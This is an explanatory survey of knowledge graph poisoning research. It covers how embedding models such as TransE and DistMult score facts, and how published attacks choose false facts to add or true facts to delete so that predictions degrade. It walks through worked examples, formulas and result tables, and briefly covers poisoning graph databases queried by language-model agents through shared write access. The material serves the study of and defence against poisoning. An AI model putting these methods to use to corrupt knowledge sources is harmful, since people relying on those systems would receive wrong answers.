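# Knowledge graph poisoning: attacks on learned embeddings and attacks on graphs queried directly

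## Two ways to use a knowledge graph: learned vectors and exact queries

A knowledge graph stores facts, each of which links two things, called entities, by a named relation. Search engines, recommendation systems and question-answering programs use these graphs. The largest contain millions of entities and billions of facts, according to *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020). Poisoning a knowledge graph means deliberately altering its facts so that a system relying on them gives a wrong output.

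How much damage an altered fact does, and where, depends on how the system uses the graph. Some systems learn a vector, a short list of numbers, for everything in the graph and then make predictions from the vectors. Others send the graph an exact query and use whatever it returns. Research on poisoning began in 2019 with systems that learn vectors. By 2026 it had extended to AI agents (programs in which a language model calls software tools) that send exact queries to a graph database. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on such agents in *Oracle Poisoning* and concluded that defences built for learned vectors are "inapplicable" there. Judging that claim requires a fairly precise understanding of both kinds of system.

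### Triples and properties

A knowledge graph is made up of triples, each consisting of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example (Albert Einstein, profession, scientist). When the graph is drawn, entities are points and each relation is a labelled arrow from head to tail. The direction matters because the reversed triple, (scientist, profession, Albert Einstein), makes no sense. One entity may appear in thousands of triples, as the head in some and the tail in others.

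*CypherBench* (2024) compares the two main ways databases store such facts. The Resource Description Framework, or RDF, writes everything as triples, and the best-known public graphs (Wikidata, DBpedia, Freebase) mostly follow it. Recording a detail about a fact in RDF, such as its date, requires an entity that stands for the fact and another triple that attaches the date to that entity. A property graph treats entities and relations as objects that carry properties, which are named values such as a version number or a review status. Property graphs have become popular in industry, and an attacker can change an answer from one by changing a property, without adding or removing a link. The embedding models described below learn from triples alone, so they can learn from a property only if someone first writes it as a triple.

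### How a model learns from triples

Knowledge graphs are missing many facts. Rossi and colleagues report that over 70% of the people in Freebase had no known place of birth and over 99% had no known ethnicity. Embedding models exist largely to fill such gaps. An embedding is the vector a model learns for an entity or a relation. A scoring function combines the three vectors of a triple into a plausibility score, where higher means more likely true.

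TransE, the model that Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced in 2013, treats a relation as a shift in space. Adding the relation's vector to the head's vector should land close to the tail's. The score is the distance by which it misses, with a minus sign in front:

f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

DistMult, from Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, multiplies where TransE adds. It takes the product of the three vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the results:

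f(h, r, t) = Σᵢ hᵢ · rᵢ · tᵢ

Swapping head and tail leaves that sum unchanged, so DistMult gives "A is the parent of B" and "B is the parent of A" the same score. DistMult still beat TransE on the Freebase data Yang and colleagues used, and it remains a standard model in the attack literature.

Training starts from random vectors. The stored triples serve as true examples, but a knowledge graph seldom records what is false, so the training procedure manufactures false examples by taking a stored triple and replacing its head or its tail with a random entity. Researchers call the result a corrupted triple. Bordes and colleagues then minimise

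L = Σ max(0, γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′))

where d is distance, (h, r, t) is a stored triple, (h′, r, t′) is a corrupted version of it and γ is a margin fixed in advance. If the corrupted triple already misses by at least γ more than the stored one, the pair contributes nothing. Otherwise a small step of gradient descent adjusts the vectors, lowering the distance for the stored triple and raising it for the corrupted one. Bordes and colleagues also hold every entity vector to length 1, because training could otherwise shrink the loss just by stretching the vectors.

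In Yang and colleagues' version of this procedure, a corrupted triple counts as false merely because the store does not hold it, so training may lower the score of a true fact that nobody has entered, along with the scores of false ones. Each entity has one vector, which every triple about it helps to position, so a new triple can change the scores of facts it does not mention.

### A drug and three diseases

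Take a store that holds a single fact, (D, treats, X), where D is a drug and X a disease. Two other diseases, Y and Z, also have vectors. Let D = (1, 0) and treats = (0, 1), so that D + treats = (1, 1). Scoring each disease by minus the squared distance from that point (squaring keeps the numbers whole and does not change the order) gives:

| Disease | Vector | Squared distance from (1, 1) | Plausibility score | Does the store hold (D, treats, disease)? |
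|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Z | (2, 1) | 1 | −1 | No |
| Y | (3, 1) | 4 | −4 | No |

The model ranks X first, Z second and Y third. The graph doesn't contain the facts that D treats Z or that D treats Y, but the model still scores and ranks both. Since X is already known, Z is the model's best suggestion for a new use of the drug, and making such suggestions is the model's purpose. Z's score of −1 means only that Z fits better than Y and worse than X. It is not a probability or a judgment on whether D treats Z.

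The vectors in the table were made up for convenience. In a trained model, the positions of Y and Z would come from other stored facts about them, and most of the table's vectors would break TransE's rule about length. The table also compares only diseases. If D itself were allowed as a candidate answer, it would score −1 and tie with Z. Toutanova and Chen avoided such results in some of their experiments in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* by allowing only candidates of a suitable type.

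### Measuring link prediction

Link prediction is the task of ranking candidates for the missing end of a triple. To test a model, researchers keep some true triples out of training. For each one, they remove the tail, score every entity in its place and note where the correct entity ranks, then do the same for the head. They summarise the ranks with mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1 divided by the rank, and Hits@10, which is the share of cases in which the correct entity ranks in the top ten.

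Suppose three tests give ranks of 1, 2 and 20. The MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.52, and Hits@10 is two thirds. The two measures respond to different kinds of damage. An attack that pushes a correct answer from first place to second halves its reciprocal rank but doesn't change Hits@10. Pushing an answer from tenth to eleventh barely changes the MRR but turns a hit into a miss.

A correct answer can also rank lower because other correct answers rank above it. If (D, treats, Z) were a true fact kept back for testing, Z would rank second in the example, behind X, even though D does treat X. Bordes and colleagues therefore proposed filtered ranks, which skip any other candidate that forms a known true triple, so Z's filtered rank is 1. On their Freebase test, filtering raised TransE's Hits@10 from 34.9% to 47.1%. Yang and colleagues trained their own TransE on the same data and reached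 53.9%, a gain they credit mainly to a different optimisation method. When judging an attack, it is therefore safer to compare the poisoned model with the same model before poisoning than with a figure from another paper.

Tied scores can also make a model look better than it is. Rossi and colleagues warn that if the correct entity always takes the best rank among tied entities, a model that gives every entity the same score looks perfect. DistMult would do this with the vectors from the drug example, where it scores all three diseases 0.

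### The benchmark graphs

Most of the embedding attacks use one or more of four small graphs.

- FB15k, which Bordes and colleagues cut from Freebase, has 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations and deals largely with films, actors, awards and sport.
- WN18, which they took from the dictionary database WordNet, links 40,943 word senses by 18 relations, mostly of the "is a kind of" sort.
- FB15k-237 is Toutanova and Chen's reduction of FB15k to 14,541 entities and 237 relations, without the relations that duplicated or reversed others.
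- WN18RR, by Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, applies the same treatment to WN18 and keeps 11 relations and 93,003 triples.

FB15k-237 and WN18RR replaced FB15k and WN18 because the older tests leaked their answers. For example, a test triple might state that one word is a broader term for another when the training data already stated that the second word is narrower than the first. Toutanova and Chen found that the training data directly linked the two entities in 80.9% of FB15k's test triples and 94% of WN18's. Dettmers and colleagues then wrote a program that only detected reversed relations. It reached an MRR of 0.963 on WN18, above every embedding model in their comparison, and 0.660 on FB15k. On FB15k-237 its MRR fell to 0.010, but on WN18RR it was still 0.35 because symmetric relations such as "similar to" had not been removed.

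This matters when comparing attack results, because Zhang and colleagues used the older pair, while *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) used the newer pair. A model that relies on a reversed copy of the answer may be easier or harder to mislead than one that has to combine several facts, so equal drops in MRR on the two pairs do not necessarily mean that the attacks are equally strong.

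### The same question as an exact query

Now put the question "what does D treat?" to the store itself. The answer is X and nothing else.

In SPARQL, the query language for RDF, a user can ask which diseases drug D treats by writing a triple with D, treats, and a variable in place of the disease. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), the current working draft of the standard, calls this a triple pattern. The query engine finds every stored triple that matches the pattern's fixed positions and returns the value in the variable's position. Here only one triple matches, so the engine returns X. It does not return Y or Z, even at a lower rank, because no stored triple links D to them through treats. A query can have no solutions, one or many. If the graph records no disease that a drug treats, the result is empty, whereas an embedding model with a vector for that drug would still rank every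 disease.

An exact query does not return near matches. In one of W3C's examples, a search for the plain text "cat" fails to find the same word stored with an English-language tag. Longer queries join several patterns, and an answer must match all of them. A query for drugs that treat a disease of the lung, for example, uses one pattern to link the drug to a disease and another to link that same disease to the lung. If either link is missing from the graph, the query does not return the drug, even if a doctor might see a strong case for it.

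Cypher, which began as the query language of the Neo4j database, does the same job for property graphs. *Formal Semantics of the Language Cypher* (Francis, Green and colleagues, 2018) defines the language mathematically, with pattern matching among its core operations. The user describes a small pattern, such as a drug node with a "treats" arrow leading to a disease node, and the engine finds every match in the stored graph (*Proving Cypher Query Equivalence*, 2025). The user can also add conditions on properties, for instance that regulators approved the drug after a given year. *Graphiti* (2025) describes a query as a function that takes a graph and returns a table.

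The answer to an exact query matches what the graph stores, but pattern matching cannot test whether the stored facts are true.

### What an attacker can do, and how false facts get in

An attacker usually wants to change the score or answer for a particular triple, called the target fact, and has a budget that limits how many changes they may make. Beyond that, the studies assume very different attackers. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker add and delete facts, up to a fixed number per target. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow only additions, and only around the entities of the target fact. They consider adding facts harder than deleting them because, on FB15k-237, there are millions of possible additions around a target but at most thousands of possible deletions.

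An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their access to the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, including its learned vectors, but can influence it only through the training triples. A less privileged attacker might see only the scores the model returns, or not even those. The white-box assumption suits a search for weaknesses, but a high success rate in such a study applies to a very well-informed attacker, and an outsider might do considerably worse.

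A direct query returns facts stored in the graph without using learned vectors, so model internals are irrelevant to the attack. The attacker in Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' study can create and delete entities and links, and alter properties. This attacker needs write access to the database, or a way to get somebody else to make the change. Meeting that condition is much harder than planting a line on a public website, though it is easy in some organisations.

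The most obvious way to insert false facts into a knowledge graph is to edit one that accepts public contributions. Zhang and colleagues point to Freebase, which drew partly on contributions from individual users. Many graphs also add facts extracted automatically from web text, so a false statement in a source document can become a stored triple without its author editing the database. An attacker who compromises the software that loads new facts into the graph can insert false triples on a larger scale.

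Shared credentials are the most important route for the agent experiments. In the deployment Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues examined, all the agents' tools shared one database session without per-user permissions, so anyone who could log in to the tools could also write to the graph. They add that in cloud deployments, programs on a user's machine may inherit saved access tokens, which narrows the difference between an insider and an intruder. Unlike edits to a public wiki, which other people can see and reverse, changes made through a shared session can affect any fact that session can reach, and the database may have no record of which user made them.

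## The first attacks: moving an entity's vector by adding or deleting facts

Training positions a model's vectors to fit the stored facts, so anyone who can add or delete facts can move a vector. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues developed a way to do this deliberately. Their attacker makes M changes per target fact to try to lower the plausibility score that the retrained model gives it. The same method can raise scores, but they only tested lowering them.

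The target fact is not in the training data. In the experiments, it is a true fact that the researchers held back for testing, so a successful attack makes the model lose a correct prediction.

The attack moves the vectors of entities, not relations. A relation such as "profession" appears in so many facts that a handful of changes barely affects its vector, whereas many entities appear in only a few facts. The attacker could move either entity in the target fact, but the steps below move the head.

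### Choosing a direction

The attacker starts with a model trained on the clean graph and works out which small movement of the head's vector would lower the target's score fastest. That direction is the opposite of the score's derivative with respect to the head:

Δ = −α · ∂f(h, r, t) / ∂h

Here f is the plausibility score, h, r and t are the target's vectors, α is a step size the attacker chooses, and Δ is the shift the attacker wants. Computing Δ requires the learned vectors and the scoring function, so this is a white-box attack.

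In the drug example, D = (1, 0), treats = (0, 1) and Z = (2, 1), so (D, treats, Z) has a score of −1. Suppose D does treat Z but the store lacks the fact. With squared distance, the derivative of the score with respect to D is −2(D + treats − Z) = (2, 0), so the score rises if D moves right and falls if it moves left. A step size of 0.5 gives Δ = (−1, 0), which moves D to (0, 0). D + treats is then (0, 1), two units from Z, and the score falls to −4.

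The method minimises the target's score, while MRR and Hits@10 measure its rank, and a lower score usually but not always means a lower rank. After the shift, X scores −1 and Y scores −9, so Z is still second of the three diseases. Z would drop in rank only if the shift left another disease's score above its own. For example, a disease at (−1, 1) would rise from −4 to −1 and overtake it.

### Ranking the possible changes

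The attacker cannot simply write (0, 0) into the model. They have to find facts whose presence or absence would lead training to put D there. Retraining the model for every candidate would take far too long, so Zhang and colleagues score each candidate with the vectors from the clean model. An added fact (h, rⱼ, tⱼ) has the benefit score

η⁺ = λ₂ f(h + Δ, rⱼ, tⱼ) − λ₃ f(h, rⱼ, tⱼ)

and a deleted fact (h, rᵢ, tᵢ) has the benefit score

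η⁻ = f(h, rᵢ, tᵢ) − λ₁ f(h + Δ, rᵢ, tᵢ)

where the λs are adjustable weights. A good addition fits the head's desired position better than its present one, because training tries to make stored facts plausible and will pull the head towards a place where the new fact fits. A good deletion is the reverse, a stored fact that fits the present position well and the desired one badly, and so helps to hold the head where it is. The attacker computes the scores, sorts them and makes the best M changes.

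Suppose an attacker has two candidate facts to add about D. Both use a relation with vector (1, 0), their tail entities have vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0), and all weights are 1.

| Tail of the added fact | Score with D at (1, 0) | Score with D at (0, 0) | Benefit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The attacker adds the fact with its tail at (1, 0). The other candidate would work against the attack because it fits D's current position perfectly. Deleting the one stored fact, (D, treats, X), also has a benefit score of 1, because that fact scores 0 now and would score −1 after the shift.

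The candidates for deletion are the stored facts that have D as their head. For additions, FB15k has about 20 million candidates per target, so Zhang and colleagues score a sample of them. On a laptop with 4 GB of memory, their program took 3.36 seconds per target to choose additions and 0.13 seconds to choose deletions.

### Why well-connected entities resist

An attacker can use a benefit score to identify which facts push the vector in the right direction, but the score doesn't measure how far the vector will move, which depends on how many other facts constrain it.

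The drug example can show this if every vector except D's stays fixed and training ignores corrupted triples. Each fact about D then fits perfectly at one position of D, and placing D at the average of those positions minimizes the total squared error. The stored fact (D, treats, X) fits best with D at (1, 0), and the chosen addition fits best with D at (0, 0). After retraining, D settles at (0.5, 0), and Z's score is −2.25 instead of the −4 it would be with D at (0, 0). If four stored facts held D at (1, 0), the same addition would move D only a fifth of the way, and Z would score −1.44. With 38 such facts, Z would score −1.05, close to the original −1.

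An entity has roughly four training facts on average in WN18RR and 38 in FB15k-237, going by the counts in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021), a separate paper from their study of inference patterns. Zhang and colleagues likewise explain that their attacks did much more damage on WN18 than on FB15k because an entity in WN18 has far fewer facts.

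### Going through the neighbours

The direct attack leaves its changes next to the target, so someone who doubts a prediction about D and Z will look first at the facts about them and may well find the false one. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose an indirect attack, which changes facts about entities one or more links away and relies on training to carry the effect back to the target.

Working backwards from D, the attacker first computes the shift they want for D, then the shift of a neighbour that would do most to draw D that way, and repeats this step along the path to the entity whose facts they will change. Under TransE with squared distance, every entity along the path should move in the same direction as D. The attacker then ranks changes to the last entity's facts by the same benefit scores as before, minus a penalty for paths through crowded entities.

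The penalty is there because the effect weakens at each step. If four facts hold D and one of the neighbours in those facts moves by a unit, D moves by about a quarter of a unit. Over a second link the fractions multiply, and a single entity with hundreds of facts can block a path almost completely. The formula for the penalty accordingly uses both the average number of facts per entity on the path and the largest number. (An exact query involves no averaging of this kind.)

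The indirect attack changes none of the facts about its target, so checking only those facts misses it. A wider check soon takes a lot of work, because the number of facts to inspect grows exponentially with the number of links. Zhang and colleagues add that a defender who found the odd facts still could not tell which prediction they were meant to spoil.

This is a fair argument, but the experiments hardly test it. They change only facts about immediate neighbours, so a check that went one link further out would cover every changed fact. At that setting, the sum in the penalty formula, as printed, has no terms, so it is unclear how the program ranked the paths. The indirect attack also needs many more changes, up to 60 per target, and a defender might notice any of them. Later attacks explicitly limit exposure.

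### What the attacks achieved

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 target facts from the test set of each of two graphs, FB15k and WN18. They attacked three models, TransE, TransR and RESCAL. TransR projects entities into a separate space for each relation before applying TransE's rule. RESCAL, an older model from which DistMult derives, gives each relation a matrix. They made the changes for all targets at once, retrained the models, and compared the results with those from the same number of random changes. The MRR figures for TransE are typical.

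| Attack | Graph | Changes per target | Clean | After random changes | After chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deletion | WN18 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Direct deletion | FB15k | 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Direct addition | WN18 | 6 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Direct addition | FB15k | 8 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Indirect deletion | WN18 | 5 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Indirect deletion | FB15k | 20 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
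| Indirect addition | WN18 | 20 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Indirect addition | FB15k | 60 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Direct deletion on WN18 is by far the most damaging. Deleting one fact per target removes at most 100 of the 141,442 training facts, yet it cuts TransE's MRR on the targets by more than two thirds. RESCAL does even worse, with its MRR falling from 0.41 to 0.02 and its Hits@10 from 0.72 to 0.05.

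Some of that damage may come from the flaw in WN18 described earlier, where the training data often contains a reversed copy of the test fact. Deleting the copy would remove the best evidence for the answer. Zhang and colleagues don't list the facts that their method deleted, so their results don't show whether this happened.

Adding facts is a weaker attack than deleting them. On FB15k, eight carefully chosen additions and eight random ones both leave TransE's MRR at 0.24. Hits@10 is 0.42 after the chosen additions and 0.46 after the random ones, a small advantage for an attacker who knows everything about the model. On WN18, the chosen additions clearly do more damage than the random ones.

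The indirect attacks probably have a real but small effect. Chosen changes beat random changes in all twelve indirect comparisons across the three models. But random indirect deletions on WN18 raised TransE's MRR by 0.05, from 0.39 to 0.44, and several of the indirect attacks lowered it by no more than that.

Each additional direct change helps the attacker less, because the attack adds or deletes the most useful facts first. Zhang and colleagues describe their budgets for direct changes as low enough to make the attack unnoticeable, but they ran no detection test, so this is an assumption.

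### CRIAGE: estimating the effect without retraining

Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019) addressed the same problem in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*. Their method, CRIAGE, looks for the single fact whose addition or removal would change a prediction the most, both to attack the model and to explain its predictions. It estimates where the vector will end up after a change, whereas Zhang and colleagues choose a desired position and look for facts that fit it.

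It considers only changes that share the target's tail entity. In DistMult and similar models the score is a product z · t, where z combines the head and relation vectors and t is the tail's vector. Pezeshkpour and colleagues assume that the change moves t and leaves z alone, so they only have to estimate how far t moves. At the end of training the forces on t balance, and the loss has zero slope there. An added fact with combined vector z′ exerts a new force (1 − φ)z′, where φ is the probability that the model already gives that fact. A fact the model already believes therefore exerts almost no force. Dividing the force by the stiffness with which the training data holds t gives the movement, and multiplying by z gives the change in the target's score:

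change ≈ z · [H + φ(1 − φ) z′z′ᵀ]⁻¹ (1 − φ) z′

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to t, and it measures how strongly the loss resists a change in t. The estimate for removing a fact is the same expression with a minus sign. H has only as many rows and columns as one entity's vector has entries, so the calculation takes little compute even on a big graph.

To check the estimate, Pezeshkpour and colleagues retrained the model for each candidate change on two tiny graphs of 14 and 104 entities. Averaged over ten targets, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was between 0.94 and 0.99. Ranking the candidates by the model's own plausibility scores gave a correlation near zero with the true effects. The influence function, an established technique, was slightly more accurate than the estimate but ran out of memory once the vectors had more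 than ten coordinates.

To choose a fact to remove, CRIAGE can try every fact that shares the target's tail. There may be 4.5 million candidate additions per target on YAGO3-10, a graph of 123,170 entities, so CRIAGE searches for the best vector z′ by gradient steps instead of trying them all. A small neural network trained on such vectors then translates z′ back into a head and a relation. On test facts, the network recovered the right pair between 89.5% and 98% of the time.

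The attacks added one false fact per target. With all 5,000 test facts of WN18 as targets, the best variant lowered DistMult's MRR from 0.938 to 0.838, while random additions lowered it to 0.926. On YAGO3-10, MRR fell from 0.458 to 0.372. The paper's introduction reports larger drops of up to 27.3 and 50.7 points in Hits@1 (the share of cases in which the correct entity comes first), but those are for the 100 targets per graph that the model had ranked first by the narrowest margins.

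Many of the chosen additions linked the tail entity through a relation meant for a different type of entity, so a check on entity types would probably catch them. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used their influence estimate to find errors, reasoning that a false fact will usually support its neighbours least. They planted one random error beside each of 100 facts. Picking the neighbour with the least influence found the error in 42% or 55% of cases, depending on the kind of error, compared with about 20% for a random pick. This is useful, but the test assumes the defender knows there is exactly one error to find.

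### How the two methods fared in later tests

Bhardwaj and colleagues re-tested both methods in 2021 on WN18RR and FB15k-237, the graphs without the reversed copies. They allowed one change per target and targeted only facts that the clean model ranked first, so every MRR started at 1.00. Zhang and colleagues had published no code, so Bhardwaj's team wrote its own version of the direct attack.

On WN18RR, the direct deletion cut TransE's MRR to 0.54, compared with 0.82 for a random deletion near the target, though this result rests on only the 15 test facts that TransE had ranked first. For ConvE, a model built on a neural network, the direct deletion gave 0.71 and random deletion 0.82. For DistMult, the direct deletion gave 0.88 and random deletion 0.87, so the direct deletion lowered MRR no more than a random one. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a benefit score built from differences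 suits models like TransE, which add vectors, better than models that multiply them. But RESCAL also multiplies, and one deletion had reduced its MRR on WN18 almost to zero. The reversed copies in WN18 or differences in the set-up could explain the contrast.

Direct additions did about as well as random ones, or worse, on every model and both graphs, though Zhang and colleagues allowed six or eight additions per target in their own tests. CRIAGE's deletions had some success against DistMult on WN18RR, lowering the MRR to 0.73, but its additions had almost no effect. CRIAGE could not run on ConvE because the matrix in its formula had no inverse.

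Bhardwaj and colleagues beat both with a much cruder method. They gave each triple a vector by multiplying its three embeddings coordinate by coordinate, as DistMult does, but without summing the result. They then deleted the nearby fact whose vector was most similar to the target's. This cut DistMult's MRR on WN18RR to 0.25, so the weak results of the 2019 deletion methods on DistMult don't show that the model is robust.

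FB15k-237 was again harder to attack, and the random changes there show how easily a reader could overestimate an attack. Deleting one random fact per target from anywhere in the graph lowered DistMult's MRR from 1.00 to 0.68. A hundred or so random deletions among 272,115 facts can hardly have caused that drop. More likely, many of the targets ranked first by a narrow margin and lost that rank when the model was retrained. CRIAGE lowered MRR to 0.62 on the same graph, which is 0.38 below the original score but only 0.06 below the score after random deletions.

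Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, reran the deletion methods as ways of explaining predictions. They used ComplEx, a relative of DistMult with complex-numbered vectors, and 50 top-ranked predictions from FB15k-237. Of these predictions, 80% still ranked first after one deletion chosen by Zhang and colleagues' score, compared with 96% after one chosen by CRIAGE. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 direct attack looks more effective here than in Bhardwaj and colleagues' results for ComplEx, where it barely beat random deletion. But the 2025 study's main comparison includes no random deletions, so the two studies are hard to reconcile.

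Later attacks need less information. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Zhao, 2024) drops the target fact and uses logical rules learned from the graph to lower performance on test facts that the attacker does not know. *LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single target and the single change but does not use the victim model's vectors or gradients. It filters the candidate facts down to a short list and asks a language model to choose from it, as in a multiple-choice question. The paper reports that this method beat the strongest earlier black-box attacks in most cases, and in some cases also beat white-box attacks, which use the model's vectors and gradients.

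## Attacks that exploit the patterns an embedding model generalises from

Facts in a knowledge graph follow patterns, so an embedding model can predict facts that the graph doesn't contain. If a graph records many marriages in both directions, as "A is married to B" and "B is married to A", a model trained on it will tend to score the second fact highly even where the graph holds only the first. The model generalises from false facts in the same way, so an attacker who adds the false fact "C is married to D" also raises the score of "D is married to C".

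In 2021, Bhardwaj and colleagues built attacks on three such patterns:

- **Symmetry:** if (x, r, y) is true, so is (y, r, x). "Married to" is a symmetric relation.
- **Inversion:** if (x, r₁, y) is true, so is (y, r, x), where r₁ and r are different relations. If Karl owns an account, the account is owned by Karl.
- **Composition:** if (x, r₁, z) and (z, r₂, y) are both true, so is (x, r, y). A person born in a city that lies in a country was born in that country.

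The model represents these patterns through the arithmetic of its vectors, not as written rules. In TransE, the vectors of two inverse relations add up to roughly zero, because following one relation and then the other leads back to the start. If r is the composition of r₁ and r₂, then r₁ + r₂ is close to r. In models that multiply vectors instead, the product is close to 1 for inverse relations and close to r for a composition. DistMult has symmetry built into its scoring function.

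### Promoting a decoy

The 2019 attacks tried to lower the target fact's own score. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead raise the score of what they call a decoy, a false fact that shares the target's relation and one of its entities. This works because link prediction depends on ranks.

The paper illustrates the attack with a fraud-detection graph of people and bank accounts. Before the attack, the model correctly predicts that Karl is affiliated with Joe, a mobster, although the graph doesn't contain that fact. The attacker picks Bob, whom nobody suspects, so the decoy triple is (Karl, affiliated with, Bob). The attacker then adds triples that connect Karl to Bob through a third entity, completing a composition pattern whose conclusion is the decoy. After retraining, the model no longer predicts the link to Joe.

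The attacker is not allowed to add the decoy itself. Filtered ranking excludes stored links from the comparison, so if the link from Karl to Bob were stored, Joe's rank would not change. This restriction comes from how researchers measure success. A real attacker could add the decoy, though anyone who looked up Karl would see it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues choose the added triples in up to three steps.

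**Relations.** To exploit symmetry, the attacker doesn't need to search for a relation, because the added triple uses the target's own. For inversion, the attacker searches the learned vectors for the relation closest to the inverse of the target's. For composition, the attacker tries every pair of relations and keeps the pair whose combination is closest to the target's relation.

**The decoy entity.** The paper tests three ways to choose it. One takes the candidate that the clean model ranks just below the correct answer, since a small push may be enough to reverse the two. Another takes the entity whose vector points furthest away from the correct entity's. The last uses a "soft truth score", which measures how well the model's current scores respect the pattern:

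soft truth = 1 − a + a·b

Here a is the model's score for the "if" part of the pattern, mapped to the range from 0 to 1, and b is the same for the decoy. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the soft truth is 0.28. If both are 0.9, it is 0.91. The attacker wants the lowest value because it identifies a decoy whose score the pattern should raise but has not yet raised. This reasoning fails for DistMult and symmetry, because a and b are always equal. The soft truth is then lowest when both are 0.5, so the attacker only selects a decoy to which the model gives a middling score.

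**The entity in between.** Only composition needs one. The attacker picks the entity that gives the completed pattern the highest soft truth.

The attacker does this for both entities in the target fact. Attacks that use symmetry or inversion therefore add two triples per target, and attacks that use composition add four.

### What each pattern achieved

Bhardwaj and colleagues attacked DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE and TransE on WN18RR and FB15k-237. They targeted every test fact that the clean model ranked in its top ten, which came to between 1,195 and 5,359 facts depending on the model and graph. The table shows MRR on the WN18RR targets for the most damaging variant of each method.

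| Model | Clean | Random additions | 2019 direct attack | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

For the first three models, symmetry does far more damage than anything else. It is also the most damaging pattern for every model on FB15k-237, but scores fall less there. DistMult drops from 0.61 to 0.46, ComplEx and ConvE from 0.61 to 0.51, and TransE from 0.63 to 0.53. Inversion and composition do little more damage than random additions. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that an attack on such a well-connected graph would need more additions per target.

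DistMult's weakness to symmetry follows from its formula. Adding (Bob, affiliated with, Karl) trains the same score as adding (Karl, affiliated with, Bob), so the attacker can insert the decoy backwards. The filter does not skip the decoy because the store holds only the reversed version. ComplEx can score the two directions differently, but Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that both ComplEx and ConvE give a triple and its reverse similar scores. WN18RR probably encourages this, since it contains many symmetric relations.

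TransE must fail for another reason. An added triple (o′, r, s) trains the model to place o′ + r at s, which moves s away from the position that predicted the right answer. The 2019 attacks produced the same displacement, and it need not make the decoy more plausible. If s moved to o′ + r, then s + r would overshoot o′ by twice the relation's vector.

The claim that symmetry worked for every model and graph is therefore true, but it makes the method sound slightly more effective than it was. On WN18RR, symmetry lowered TransE's MRR to 0.24, which only matched the 2019 direct attack and was not far below the 0.28 from random additions near the target. The result also depended on the choice of decoy. When the attacker chose decoys by soft truth, TransE's MRR on WN18RR rose from 0.36 to 0.57.

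Every variant of the composition attack backfired on TransE, raising MRR to at least 0.53. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the additions had improved the decoys' ranks, as intended, but had also helped the targets. Their explanation is that WN18RR contains no composed relations of its own, so TransE, which handles composition well, benefited from the added ones.

Inversion looks weak largely because neither benchmark graph has inverse relations for a model to learn. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the older WN18, which does. ComplEx scored 0.99 both before the attacks and after random additions, but fell to 0.89 under the symmetry attack and 0.84 under the inversion attack. Working graphs often contain inverse pairs such as "owns" and "is owned by", so the results on the cleaned benchmarks may understate the risk from inversion.

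### Deleting the evidence for a prediction

An attacker can also make a prediction fail by removing true triples that support it. In a companion paper from the same year, Bhardwaj and colleagues look for the stored triple that contributed most to a prediction and delete it.

A triple's influence is how far the target's score would fall if the attacker deleted the triple and retrained the model. To avoid retraining, the paper estimates influence with three methods from research on explaining model predictions.

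Instance similarity, the crude method described earlier, assumes that the model relied on triples whose vectors resemble the target's. Gradient similarity compares what the two triples do in training. Each triple has a gradient g, which gives the change in the model's vectors that would alter that triple's loss fastest. If the gradients of a stored triple x and the target z point the same way, a training step that improves x also improves z. The influence function goes further and allows for how strongly the rest of the data resists a change:

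influence of x on z = g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

H is the matrix of second derivatives from CRIAGE's formula, extended from one entity's vector to every parameter in the model. It is far too large to invert, so the program approximates the result, which takes one pass through the training data for each target.

The next table shows the MRR left after one deletion per target on WN18RR, with angle as the measure of similarity.

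| Model | Random deletion near the target | Instance similarity | Gradient similarity | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| ConvE | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| TransE | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

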